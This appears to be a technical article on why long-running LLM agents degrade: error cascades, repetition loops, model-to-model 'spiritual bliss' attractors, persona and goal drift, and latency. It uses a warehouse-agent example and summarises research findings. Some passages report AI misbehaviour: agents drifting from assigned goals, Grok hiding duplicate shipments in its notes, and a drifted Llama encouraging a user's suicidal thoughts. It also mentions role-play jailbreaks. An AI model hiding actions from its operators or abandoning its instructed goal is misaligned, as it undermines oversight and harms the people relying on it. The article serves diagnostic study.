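These figures are easy to overinterpret, because four of the six tasks are pass or fail. A model that solves such a task on six attempts out of ten gets the maximum score for both aptitude and unreliability, so a fall from ten successes to six would count entirely as lost reliability. The split does show that models could usually still solve the task on a good attempt, which is why Laban and colleagues advise users to gather their requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

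The researchers trace the failures to models giving complete answers too early, filling gaps with assumptions, and then patching their old answers when new facts arrived, so that the answers grew longer but kept the original guess. Setting the temperature to zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's choice of words, still left a gap of about 30 points between good and bad attempts.

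Unlike in the running-total experiment, reasoning didn't help. OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1 lost about as much as the other models, and their replies were a third longer, which left more room for assumptions. This may be because a model can recompute a running total from words it has already seen, but can't work out a repair bill that the user hasn't mentioned.

### How much of the loss comes from the model's own replies

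When an instruction is split, the information arrives late and the model's early replies join the context. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) separated these two changes. They took finished conversations from the same test, kept the user's messages, replaced each of the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again.

On the pass-or-fail tasks, editing the conversations turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Filler of the same length as the original replies worked just as well, so the benefit didn't come from shortening the text. Because some answers would have changed on a second attempt without any edits, Li and colleagues also regenerated answers from 40 unedited conversations with Qwen3-14B. The edited versions scored much higher.

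Across all five models and six tasks, however, removing the model's replies raised the average score only from 0.550 to 0.577. That recovered roughly a seventh of the loss from splitting the instructions, which averaged about 0.19. This figure understates the harm done by bad replies, because the edit also removed good ones. Scores on function-calling tasks rose by 0.22, while programming scores fell by 0.13, perhaps because early drafts of a program contain work worth keeping.

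Li and colleagues then replaced one reply at a time in 237 conversations that had gone wrong. On average, 32 per cent of the replacements helped, 58 per cent made no difference and 11 per cent did harm. How recent a reply was barely predicted whether it mattered, so an operator who wants to remove the damaging message can't assume it is the latest one.

### Newer models on these tests

Newer models lose somewhat less. When Laban's team repeated the test on models from GPT-5 onward, the average loss was 33 per cent, down from 39, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Some models lost only 10 to 20 per cent on Python programming. In Li and colleagues' version, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 0.137 and Grok 4.5 lost 0.164 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.193 for the much older GPT-4o.

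Real users also change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) uses conversations in which the user adds details, revises earlier ones and switches to a related task, doing each twice. The final request is always the original one, so the same checker can mark the response. The table gives percentage success rates for the complete request and then for the changing conversation.

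| Model | Maths problems | Database queries | Web research | Software issues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98 → 82 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |

The most surprising result is in the easiest column, where models that almost never fail a school maths problem fail about one in five after six changes. The software column is based on only 50 issues, so GPT 5.5's drop is a difference of three issues. Three other models scored zero in that column, and Tack and colleagues report that several agents used up their tool calls, mostly on searching through files.

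Some of these failures come from the user's outdated statements, which would mislead a model even if it had never made an error. The model can make this worse by repeating them in its replies. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a price that had been replaced after several revisions because its earlier replies still contained the old values, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 were steadier.

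If errors kept causing further errors, scores should fall further with each exchange. *ToolTurns* (2026) found otherwise in conversations with two follow-up requests, where Claude Opus 4.8 scored 74.7 per cent on the opening request, about 65 on the first follow-up and 68.6 on the second. The scoring may penalise follow-ups unfairly, because the judge isn't shown evidence the agent gathered earlier, and two follow-ups are too few to rule out a slow decline. Still, the result looks more like a one-off drop from having a conversation history than a decline caused by accumulating errors.

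### The argument that collapse is inevitable

The formula r^H implies that the chance of an error-free run shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer if per-step reliability is below 1. The computer scientist Yann LeCun drew a bleak conclusion from this in a 2023 talk, on a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Sinha and colleagues use the same formula to make an optimistic point. Raising per-step reliability from 99 to 99.9 per cent extends the length at which half of runs succeed from 69 steps to 693.

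Both calculations assume that errors are never repaired. The first correctly gives the chance of a flawless run, but a warehouse only needs an agent whose records and plans are right most of the time and which soon corrects them when they are wrong.

A simple model allows for this by putting the agent in one of two states, on track or off track. At each step, an agent that is on track makes an error with probability p, and an agent that is off track recovers with probability q. If xₜ is the probability of being on track at step t, then

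xₜ₊₁ = (1 − p) xₜ + q (1 − xₜ)

The first term covers agents that stay on track and the second covers those that return to it. In the long run the two flows balance, x stops changing, and

x = q / (p + q)

With an error rate of 2 per cent, the chance of recovery makes an enormous difference.

| Recovery probability per step (q) | Average steps to recover | On track at step 100 | On track in the long run |
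|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never recovers | 13% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 37% | 33% |
| 0.05 | 20 | 71% | 71% |
| 0.30 | 3.3 | 94% | 94% |

In every row, only 13 per cent of runs complete 100 steps without an error. But in the last row, errors occur about every 50 steps and last about three, so the agent is usually on track. Imperfect reliability alone therefore does not cause collapse.

Self-conditioning makes the outlook worse because it can change both p, the chance of going off track, and q, the chance of recovering. If a history full of errors raised p from 0.02 to 0.10 and cut q from 0.30 to 0.05, the long-run share of time on track would fall from 94 to 33 per cent. An agent could then run well for weeks, make a cluster of errors, and stay much less reliable afterwards, even though its weights and tasks had not changed.

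The pessimistic argument also applies to errors that nobody can repair. Suppose that one error in 50 permanently ruins a run and that the agent otherwise recovers as in the table's last row. About 69 per cent of runs would survive 1,000 steps, but only about 2 per cent would survive 10,000. Most mistakes in a warehouse don't ruin a run. Sending a truck to the wrong city costs money but doesn't make the next order harder, whereas deleting the only record of customers' reservations might.

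### What models do after a mistake

The evidence on recovery is mixed, and much of it comes from artificial tasks. In the first Vending-Bench, agents rarely recovered from their meltdowns. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) found that, in fully predictable environments, agents that chose one step at a time rarely succeeded after an early error. Agents that compared the consequences of whole sequences of steps recovered wherever the first error occurred.

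Recovery also appears to be partly separate from the ability to carry out a long task. In *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models*, Schweim and Ahmad (2026) found only a partial correlation between the two. GPT-5 did best on both, but some smaller models recovered well despite handling only moderately long chains, so a tester who knows p still has to measure q.

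Giving the model no history prevents self-conditioning but can also prevent recovery from errors. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, tested this approach on a puzzle in which rows of red and blue checkers must swap places. They told the model the winning strategy and used a separate call for each move, showing it only the current board. This generally worked better than asking for the whole solution at once. But if one call returns a wrong board, the next call cannot detect the error, so q is zero. Pushkin and Abbé call this the "no-recovery bottleneck".

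The bottleneck matters because models almost never failed on most moves but were wrong more than half the time on a few. In those errors, they usually added or dropped a checker in a long row of the same colour. Taking the majority answer from several calls can't fix these errors. If a model gives the right board 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong board 60 per cent of the time, a vote among 101 calls picks the right board only about 2 per cent of the time.

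Their method, LEAD, also asks for several answers. When they disagree, it has the model play out the next eight moves from both the current board and the previous one, discards sequences that contradict the moves already made, and takes a vote among the rest. The table shows how often OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle, in per cent.

| Checkers per side | Moves needed | One call per move | With majority voting | With LEAD |
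|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 143 | 14 | 76 | 100 |
| 12 | 168 | 0 | 16 | 56 |
| 13 | 195 | 0 | 0 | 76 |

LEAD used about 7 million tokens per solution at the largest size, compared with 1.5 million for voting. It catches errors before the harness commits to a move but can't repair a wrong move afterwards, although Pushkin and Abbé describe it as restoring recovery. In the two-state model, LEAD mainly lowers p on the hard steps.

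The puzzle also shows that correct history can help. On the hardest move in a larger version, GPT-5.2 was right 50 per cent of the time when it started at that move, 74 per cent when it started one move earlier and 100 per cent when it started two moves earlier. A harness that erases all history to prevent self-conditioning would lose this benefit.

### Why outside checks raise the chance of recovery

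To recover from an error, an agent has to notice it and then fix it, so q is roughly the product of the probabilities of these two steps. Noticing is often the less likely step. If the warehouse agent rereads its notes to check that 46 pumps are free, it finds the same wrong figure, whereas a query to the stock database returns 36 because the database doesn't depend on the agent's notes.

Suppose an agent has a 2 per cent error rate per step and repairs 80 per cent of the errors it notices. If it notices one error in ten at each step, its chance of repairing an error, q, is 0.08, and it is on track 80 per cent of the time. If an outside check reveals nine in ten, q rises to 0.72 and the agent is on track 97 per cent of the time, even though the model itself has not improved.

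Research on self-correction fits this account. Chen and colleagues report in their survey that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. Albayaydh and colleagues describe results on TravelPlanner, which tests whether an agent can plan a trip that satisfies many constraints. GPT-4 produced a valid plan 0.6 per cent of the time and stronger reasoning models about 10 per cent, but the best combination of reasoning models with external verifiers and critics reached about 65 per cent. The verifiers could identify which constraint a plan had broken, much as Lean did for the agents writing proofs.

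A second model is a weaker check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Pushkin and Abbé found that different models struggled with largely different moves in the checkers puzzle, so a model from another family may catch errors that a second copy of the first would miss. The checking model still needs access to the facts, since any model that reads only the false note will also conclude that 46 pumps are free.

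### Recognising an error cascade

The clearest sign that errors are causing further errors is that they cluster after the first one. An operator can compare the error rate at step 50 across many runs, between those that had an error in the previous ten steps and those that didn't. A higher rate in the first group suggests a cascade, but difficult orders can also arrive in clusters, so the comparison needs orders of similar difficulty.

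The content of the later errors helps to identify the mechanism. If they all repeat the figure of 46 pumps, the agent is carrying over one false record, and correcting that record should stop them. If the agent also starts to get dates, addresses and truck bookings wrong, self-conditioning is more likely. Answers that grow longer with each correction but keep an early assumption suggest the pattern that Laban and colleagues found. An error that occurs at the same step in every run, even with a clean history, suggests that the step itself is hard.

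To confirm the diagnosis, the operator can replay a failed step from two copies of the context, as in the test for a missing rule, but with the agent's earlier mistakes corrected in one copy without changing its length. If the agent does much better with the corrected copy, the errors were the cause. If it does badly with both, the length of the history or the difficulty of the step is a better explanation. Rerunning the uncorrected copy is essential because a second attempt sometimes succeeds by chance. When Li and colleagues repeated 60 of their most influential edits at temperature zero, only 43 had the same kind of effect in all three runs.

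## Diagnosing repetition and changes of character in open-ended loops

An agent's earlier output can lead to mistakes even if all of it was true. Suppose no orders reach the warehouse between midnight and 04:00, and the harness wakes the agent every two minutes. By 04:00 the context holds 120 copies of "No new orders. No action needed." When an order arrives at 04:02, those copies make the agent more likely to repeat the same reply, although it is now wrong. This resembles self-conditioning, except that the history contains no errors for an operator to correct.

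This kind of feedback may also contribute to stranger changes, in which a model abandons its task, its usual manner or its goal.

### A phrase that makes itself more likely

In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Ari Holtzman and colleagues reported that each repetition of a phrase raised the probability that the model would produce it again, and that software that always chose the most likely continuation tended to get stuck. Their remedy was to sample only from the most likely tokens, as Anthropic does with Claude. In *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), Jin Xu and colleagues found the same feedback for whole sentences, usually stronger for those that the model initially gave a high probability.

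A little arithmetic shows why rising probabilities matter. Suppose that after the nth repetition a model breaks off with probability eₙ. The chance that it never breaks off is

(1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃) …

If eₙ stays at 5 per cent, this product shrinks to zero, and the loop ends after 20 repetitions on average. If eₙ starts at 50 per cent but halves with each repetition, 29 per cent of loops never end. Once every token of the repeated phrase has more than 99 per cent of the probability, restricting random draws with a 99 per cent cut-off removes all the alternatives, and the model can't leave the loop unless its context changes.

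A model can be stuck in a loop without repeating itself word for word. *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when a model paraphrases a text and then keeps paraphrasing the result, the output settles into a cycle of two alternating versions. The proposed explanation is that paraphrasing is reversible, so rewording the second version can easily lead back to the first. The same pattern appeared in other reversible tasks, including polishing a text and translating it back and forth. An agent that tidies its notes at every step could fall into such a cycle. A check that compares each version only with the previous one would show constant progress, so the harness should also compare each version with the one two steps back.

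Model collapse sounds similar but comes from training new models on text that earlier models generated. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, who described it in *Nature* in 2024, found that rare kinds of content disappear from the models' output. Emptying the context ends a repetition loop but doesn't undo model collapse, which changes the weights and so affects every fresh session.

### Conversations that end in the same place

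An attractor state is a pattern of behaviour that open-ended runs settle into from many starting points. The best-known example comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's May 2025 report on testing the model. Researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them minimal prompts such as "You have complete freedom". In 90 to 100 per cent of conversations, the copies soon began to discuss consciousness or their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most conversations had reached themes such as cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages.

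Across 200 such conversations, the word "consciousness" appeared an average of 96 times per conversation, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic named the pattern the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies the 90 per cent figure to the whole progression towards bliss, but Anthropic gives it only for the early talk about consciousness.

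Even when given a specific task or role, Claude Opus 4 reached spiritual bliss within 50 turns in about 13 per cent of automated tests. In one such case, the model began by planning a criminal network and ended with lines about a "gateless gate". Letting the two copies end their conversation made more difference than giving the model a task. They stopped after about seven turns, usually after discussing some philosophy and thanking each other but before reaching spiritual bliss.

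Anthropic repeated the experiment across several generations of Claude for the Claude Mythos Preview system card, published in April 2026. Each model had 200 conversations of 30 turns.

| Model | Most common topic | Common ending |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Consciousness | Spiritual bliss (32%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Whether the exchange was a performance (46%) | Single emoji sent back and forth (57%) |
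| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty about its own experience (50%) | Circular discussion of how to stop (55%) |

Anthropic found that conversations stopped ending in bliss from the 4.5 generation onwards. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen, 2026) reports that in 60-message conversations between copies of the same model, four of the six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, entered phases of spiritual bliss in the first half. The two results may be compatible, because Anthropic classified how conversations ended, and a conversation could pass through a spiritual phase and still end in an exchange of waving hands. The prompts and the definitions of bliss may also have differed.

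Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested how safely the models behaved after these conversations, partly by giving them hazardous scientific requests. The safest responses came after conversations that had reached bliss. A strange ending is therefore not always dangerous, but a warehouse agent that has drifted into writing poetry is still no longer doing its task.

### Debates between models

Ko and Geiping looked for attractors in more ordinary conversations. They had pairs of models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, with one model supporting a statement and the other opposing it. Some pairs were two copies of the same model, and others were two different models.

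To test whether each model had its own end point, Ko and Geiping converted every final response into 384 numbers that represent its meaning and subtracted the average for its topic. They then calculated a basin separation score, which is the average squared distance between one model's final responses and those of the nearest other model, divided by the spread of the first model's responses around their own centre. Every model scored above one, from 1.50 for Nemotron to 4.08 for Gemini Flash, which they interpret as evidence that the models end in separate regions.

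However, this score can never be below one. If W_A and W_B are the spreads of the two models' responses, measured as average squared distances from the centre, and D is the distance between the two centres, the formula simplifies to

score = 1 + (W_B + D²) / W_A

Two models whose responses were scattered in the same way around the same centre would score 2, so a score above one is not evidence of separation. Four of the eight models scored below 2.

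The models' behaviour is better evidence that they differ. A judge model rated each turn for several traits on a scale from 0 to 1. For commenting on the conversation itself, Claude Haiku scored 0.33 and Qwen 3.5 scored 0.12. For agreement, Nemotron scored 0.84 and Grok scored 0.12. Ko and Geiping also tried replacing the opposing roles with a neutral one and, separately, repeating some debates with different random draws. Both experiments gave the same general pattern, so the end points don't seem to be products of the debate format or of chance.

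When different models debated, their final responses were on average 24 per cent closer together than when each debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved further towards its partners than Claude Haiku did, averaging 0.67 against 0.27 on a scale where 0 means that a model ends where it would have ended with its own copy and 1 means that it ends at its partner's usual end point. Some of this movement would appear even without any influence, because a model's final response varies from run to run. Part of its distance from the other model is therefore chance, and a second run would tend to land closer. The trait ratings suggest that some of the influence is real, because other models commented on the conversation more when debating Claude Haiku than when debating their own copies.

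Twenty turns are too few to show what happens over months. The final response in these debates is the one at turn 20, when the conversation may not have settled. The warehouse agent would pass that point early in its first night, before the harness first compacted its context. Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview describes what happened when a user sent only the word "hi" again and again. The model expressed puzzlement for about seven turns, then invented a story or a game and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns. Its replies eventually shrank to one or two emoji, or to "hi", but only well after turn 20. Claude's radio station on Andon FM likewise went through several phases over a period of months.

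### Drifting away from the assistant character

Developers train a model to play a helpful assistant, but the model can also imitate many other characters. In persona drift, the model gradually moves away from the character and manner that training gave it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure this drift inside three open models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

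Their measure uses activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token.

1. They chose 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role under five different instructions, giving 1,200 responses per role.
2. A judge model removed responses that didn't express the role.
3. They averaged the activations over the remaining responses to get one list of numbers for each role.
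4. They did the same for the model's ordinary assistant responses and subtracted the average of the roles.

The result is a direction in the space of activations, called the Assistant Axis. Roles such as consultant, reviewer and analyst lie towards the assistant end, and roles such as ghost, bard and hermit lie towards the other. The axis closely matches the main way the roles differ from one another, which was very similar in all three models. Pushing the activations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human biography or an invented name. Stronger pushes often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

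Lu and colleagues then tracked the models' positions on the axis over conversations of up to 15 turns, with another model playing the user. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing, but drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Pressing a model to reflect on itself or disclosing emotional distress caused drift, whereas asking technical questions or requesting a checklist kept the model near the assistant end.

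The direction of the conversation seems to matter more than its length. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message, which explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in position but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous response. Drift can therefore reverse quickly. In one conversation, Qwen accepted the role of a broker of illegal financial information and answered several unethical questions. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, the model returned to the assistant range and refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns. This is encouraging for the warehouse agent, which mostly handles bounded requests, but two agents left to chat overnight receive no such requests to bring them back.

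Drift can do real harm. In a test conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama drifted steadily and eventually encouraged the user's suicidal thoughts. To prevent this, Lu and colleagues developed activation capping, which sets a floor under the model's position on the axis. If h is the activations at one layer of the model, v is the axis scaled to length one, and τ is the floor, then whenever ⟨h, v⟩, the position along the axis, falls below τ, the software replaces h with

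h + (τ − ⟨h, v⟩) v

This raises the position to exactly τ and leaves everything else about the activations unchanged. If the position is already at or above τ, the software does nothing. Capping several neighbouring layers at once worked best, with 8 of 64 layers capped in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama. When the distressing conversation was replayed with capping, Llama recognised the danger and suggested that the user seek contact with other people.

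Capping also reduced harmful responses by nearly 60 per cent on prompts that assign a model a role to get it to break its rules. These prompts had worked 65 to 89 per cent of the time without capping, so perhaps a quarter to a third would still succeed with it. Capping did not lower performance on tests of mathematics, general knowledge, instruction following and emotional intelligence.

None of the three models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning, and the study included no test of capping on a run lasting days. Capping also requires access to a model's activations, so a distributor that rents a commercial model over the internet would have to rely on the developer to apply it.

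### Changes in the goal

An agent can undergo goal drift, a change in its goal, while keeping its usual manner. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested four models as managers of a simulated stock portfolio. The standing instructions set one goal, such as minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio, while the agent received emails and news articles promoting another, such as profit. In a harder version, the agent first had to pursue profit for up to 64 steps, or about 90,000 tokens, and then return to reducing emissions. The longest runs exceeded 100,000 tokens.

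Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It never bought the wrong kind of stock in 240 runs of the harder version. But after the longest profit phase, with emails still urging it to make money, it failed to sell most of the polluting stocks it had already bought. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps. In general, the models drifted more by failing to undo old decisions than by making new bad ones. An operator who reviews only an agent's actions would miss much of this drift, because failing to sell a stock leaves no entry in the log.

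Arike and colleagues tested several possible causes of drift. They replaced the profit phase with a single repeated token of the same total length to see whether the instructions had become too distant. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. They then kept the real messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, and drift increased with the number of random replies. This suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant. In another test, they cleared the context at the end of the profit phase but kept the portfolio. Drift no longer increased with the length of that phase, so the growing complexity of the portfolio wasn't the cause.

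Arike and colleagues advised against using their test to compare future frontier models, because it was already too easy for the best agent. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which showed almost no drift in 30 steps under pressure alone.

The results were much worse when a newer model took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently in every version of the stock-trading test. The effect depends heavily on the task, since most models recovered in a simpler simulation where they had to decide the order of patients in an emergency room.

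When someone upgrades the model behind a running agent, the new model may adopt the old one's habits from the context, even if it almost never drifts in its own sessions. Changing the agent's instructions can fail in a similar way. Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the standing instructions after 15 steps without announcing the change in a new message. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept to the old goal, while the reasoning version of Claude and all the GPT and Gemini models were much better at switching.

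### What drives these changes

The blogger Scott Alexander attributes spiritual bliss to the amplification of small biases, one of several earlier explanations that Ko and Geiping review. If each copy of a model responds with 10 per cent more enthusiasm than its partner showed, the enthusiasm is about 17 times as strong after 30 turns. This explains why conversations escalate and why two copies of one model are an especially unstable pair. It explains opinions less well, because when Ko and Geiping's models discussed a topic in neutral roles, their stances settled at different levels instead of becoming steadily more extreme. Amplification alone also doesn't explain why newer models end in circular goodbyes.

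Another possibility is that the standing instructions lose influence as the text grows. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2024) found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself, and they attributed it to the model's declining attention to its instructions. This may well happen in some models, but it can't be the general cause. Distance from the instructions produced little goal drift by itself in the stock-trading test, and the models in Lu and colleagues' conversations drifted even though they had no standing instructions.

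The blogger nostalgebraist argues that developers never fully defined the assistant character, so a model fills the gaps with patterns from its training. The Assistant Axis gives this some support. Models that haven't yet learned to be assistants already have a version of the axis, and moving them towards its assistant end makes them less likely to describe a spiritual or religious purpose. A model that drifts from its assistant character might therefore become more spiritual, which would fit the bliss conversations, but Lu and colleagues did not measure the axis during one. The explanation's main weakness is that it is hard to disprove, because an undefined character could turn into almost anything.

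The behaviour may also be a fairly sensible response to a task with no end. Claude Opus 4 stopped before reaching bliss when it could, and two copies of Mythos Preview that keep saying goodbye are arguably doing the right thing in a harness that gives them no way to leave. Anthropic observed that all its models lacked direction without an outside objective, and that the small projects they invented faded within a few turns. But this can't explain the 13 per cent of task-based tests in which models reached bliss, or why agents keep the wrong stocks despite instructions to sell.

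The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. An endless task removes the usual interruptions, so the model's output reinforces itself, and training determines where the conversation ends up. This would explain why the endings differ between generations of Claude while the lack of direction persists. The combined explanation is still a hypothesis, because no experiment has varied all these factors in the same conversations. Goal drift probably needs less explanation, since copying earlier behaviour accounts for most of what Arike and colleagues observed.

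### Recognising a loop or a drift

The simplest sign of a loop is output that stays the same while the input changes. Two hundred entries reading "No new orders" are fine on a quiet night but alarming if the database shows three new orders. The harness can measure how much of each response repeats the last few and compare that with how much the incoming events have changed. A rising ratio of messages to actions is another warning. Message volume alone can be mistaken for productive work, as it would have been when the two agents in Anthropic's office shop exchanged messages about transcendence all night.

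Signs of persona drift are that the agent begins to discuss itself, the conversation or its feelings, or that its messages become steadily warmer or more poetic. A single odd message is weak evidence, particularly if a customer asked for it. Goal drift is harder to see because an agent may still state its goal correctly while acting against it, as several models did in Menon and colleagues' study. The operator should therefore compare the agent's decisions with its instructions, including anything it has failed to do, such as releasing a hold on ten pumps that the hospital no longer needs.

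Two quick tests on a copy of the session help to confirm the cause. The operator can first send the copy a bounded request, such as listing the orders due at 06:00. If the agent answers normally and continues to work normally, it probably lacked a task. If it soon returns to the same behaviour, the operator can empty the copy's context but keep its files. If the agent then recovers, its earlier output was probably the cause, and replaying the session without the repetitive or out-of-character messages can confirm this. If the behaviour continues with an empty context, the agent may have written it into its notes, as Grok did with its policy of hiding duplicate shipments. If it also appears after a full reset, the cause is the model, its instructions or the task. Several fresh sessions that start from different orders and all drift to the same ending would indicate an attractor, in which case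 restarting the agent would only delay the next occurrence.

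## Testing whether a model keeps up with events in real time

An agent can have a clean history, a clear goal and accurate notes, and still act on a situation that no longer exists. While the warehouse agent decides how to allocate the last 36 pumps, a clerk may sell five of them at the counter. How often this happens depends on how fast the warehouse changes and on the agent's latency.

### How quickly an observation goes out of date

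Suppose relevant changes arrive at random, independently of one another, at an average rate of λ per second, and a response takes L seconds. The chance that nothing has changed by the time the agent acts is

P(no change) = e^(−λL)

If the scene changes once every ten seconds on average, λ is 0.1 per second. After a ten-second response, the scene is still unchanged 37 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent after a 0.2-second response.

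The formula is only a rough guide, because real changes often come in bursts. Only changes the agent can't predict should count. A driver can work out where a car moving at a steady speed will be in four seconds, so its movement doesn't make the driver's last glance useless. L should also include any time the observation spent waiting before the agent used it. If the agent reads a stock figure at 02:00 and relies on it at 03:00, L includes that hour as well as the seconds of reasoning.

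### One hundred games against the clock

*Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) used 100 small video games, published in October, to measure how much latency hurts a model's performance. In one, the player enters a code by clicking the keys of an on-screen keyboard that keeps rotating, so a key may have moved by the time the click lands.

For each game, one coding agent wrote the game and a solver that could read its internal state, to prove that a solution existed. Another agent then looked for faults and for shortcuts, such as a brake that would stop the moving parts. Every game has a matched version with the same goal, controls and difficulty, but with the timing changed so that the player doesn't have to act in real time. The models being tested saw only screenshots and acted only through a mouse and keyboard.

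The table shows the percentage of games that GPT-6 Astra passed at the hardest level, with two settings for how much it reasons.

| Condition | Low effort | Very high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Live, at normal speed | 8 | 9 |
| Slowed 4 times | – | 17 |
| Slowed 16 times | – | 48 |
| Slowed 64 times | 42 | 57 |
| Paused while the model responds | 58 | 75 |
| Live, but allowed to write code | 14 | 31 |
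| Matched versions | 58 | 66 |

Claude Opus 5.5 passed 5 per cent of the live games and 57 per cent of the matched versions. The smaller GPT-6 Luna passed 1 and 17 per cent respectively. Two open Qwen models failed almost all of the games in both forms, so speed was not their main problem.

For Astra, it clearly was. Slowing a game changes only how much happens while the model responds. Aggarwal and Welleck note that agents often take more than ten seconds to choose an action. At a 64-fold slowdown, only 0.16 seconds of game time passed during ten seconds of reasoning. The harness typically added less than 50 milliseconds between sending an action and receiving the next screenshot.

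Even at that slowdown, Astra stayed 18 points below its paused score, possibly because small risks add up over a game. If something unpredictable happens once per second of game time, the scene stays the same during a 0.16-second delay 86 per cent of the time, but it stays the same during five such delays in a row only 46 per cent of the time.

Astra did better on paused games than on the matched versions. Pausing gives the model a still picture to act on, whereas the matched versions contain movement, and 82 per cent of them require the player to reason about how things change over time.

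The games are hard for people too. One of the researchers passed 9 of 20 games that they had not seen before, averaging 2.2 minutes per game. Astra took 7.2 minutes and cost $4.50 per attempt. With one person and 20 games, the human pass rate could plausibly be from 26 to 66 per cent, but even the bottom of that range is far above Astra's 9 per cent.

### Why more reasoning barely helps

With the game paused, raising Astra's reasoning effort added 17 points to its score. In live play it added one. A small extension of the staleness formula explains the difference. If q is the chance that the agent picks the right action for the scene it saw, the chance that the action is still right when it takes effect is about

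q · e^(−λL)

More reasoning raises q but also raises L. It helps only if q grows by a larger factor than e^(λΔL), where ΔL is the extra time. With one change every ten seconds, three more seconds of reasoning must improve q by a factor of 1.35, such as from 60 to 81 per cent. With one change every second, the factor is 20, which is impossible unless the quick answer was nearly always wrong. Slowing that rate 64-fold lowers the factor to 1.05, and at that slowdown the higher reasoning effort scored 57 per cent against 42 for the lower.

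A model can get around this trade-off by writing code. When Aggarwal and Welleck let Astra run programs, it wrote a script that found the rotating keys by matching images and clicked them within 200 milliseconds. In a game about a safe with moving gears, its script tracked marks on the gears and estimated when to release the clutch. Astra did its slow reasoning in advance and left the fast responses to the script. Using code more than tripled Astra's live score but raised Luna's only from 1 to 5 per cent, so the method depends on strong programming skills. It also fails when a script can't reliably extract the relevant details from the image, which may be why Astra's score with code was still less than half its paused score.

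### Models that take in speech and video as it arrives

Most models wait for a complete input before they start to respond. Streaming models, such as OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, take in sound or images continuously and are built to answer quickly. Decision models are also fast, and choose from a list of options without writing text.

*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang et al., 2026) compared 12 models of all three kinds on 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes, and 20 games. The table gives results for some of these models, at low reasoning effort where that setting exists. The live figures average three runs, while the paused ones appear to come from a single run of 50 tasks, so small differences between them mean little.

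| Model | Kind | Seconds per decision | Success live (%) | Success paused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 3.3 | 42 | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Standard | 2.7 | 27 | 60 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 4.5 | 18 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 3.7 | 15 | 62 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | Streaming | 1.6 | 15 | 16 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | Streaming | 3.3 | 13 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Streaming | 3.3 | 6 | – |
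| OpenAI Decisions | Decision | 1.1 | 9 | – |
| Jev 1.13 | Decision | 0.5 | 12 | – |

Stopping the clock quadrupled Opus 5's success but made almost no difference to GPT-Realtime-2. GPT-Realtime-2, a streaming model, was fast enough to use most of its skill, but it wasn't skilled enough to do well. The table somewhat understates Jev's performance. Jev accepts no images, so it could not play the 20 games, and its percentage appears to count them all as failures. On the web tasks alone, it would be about 20 per cent.

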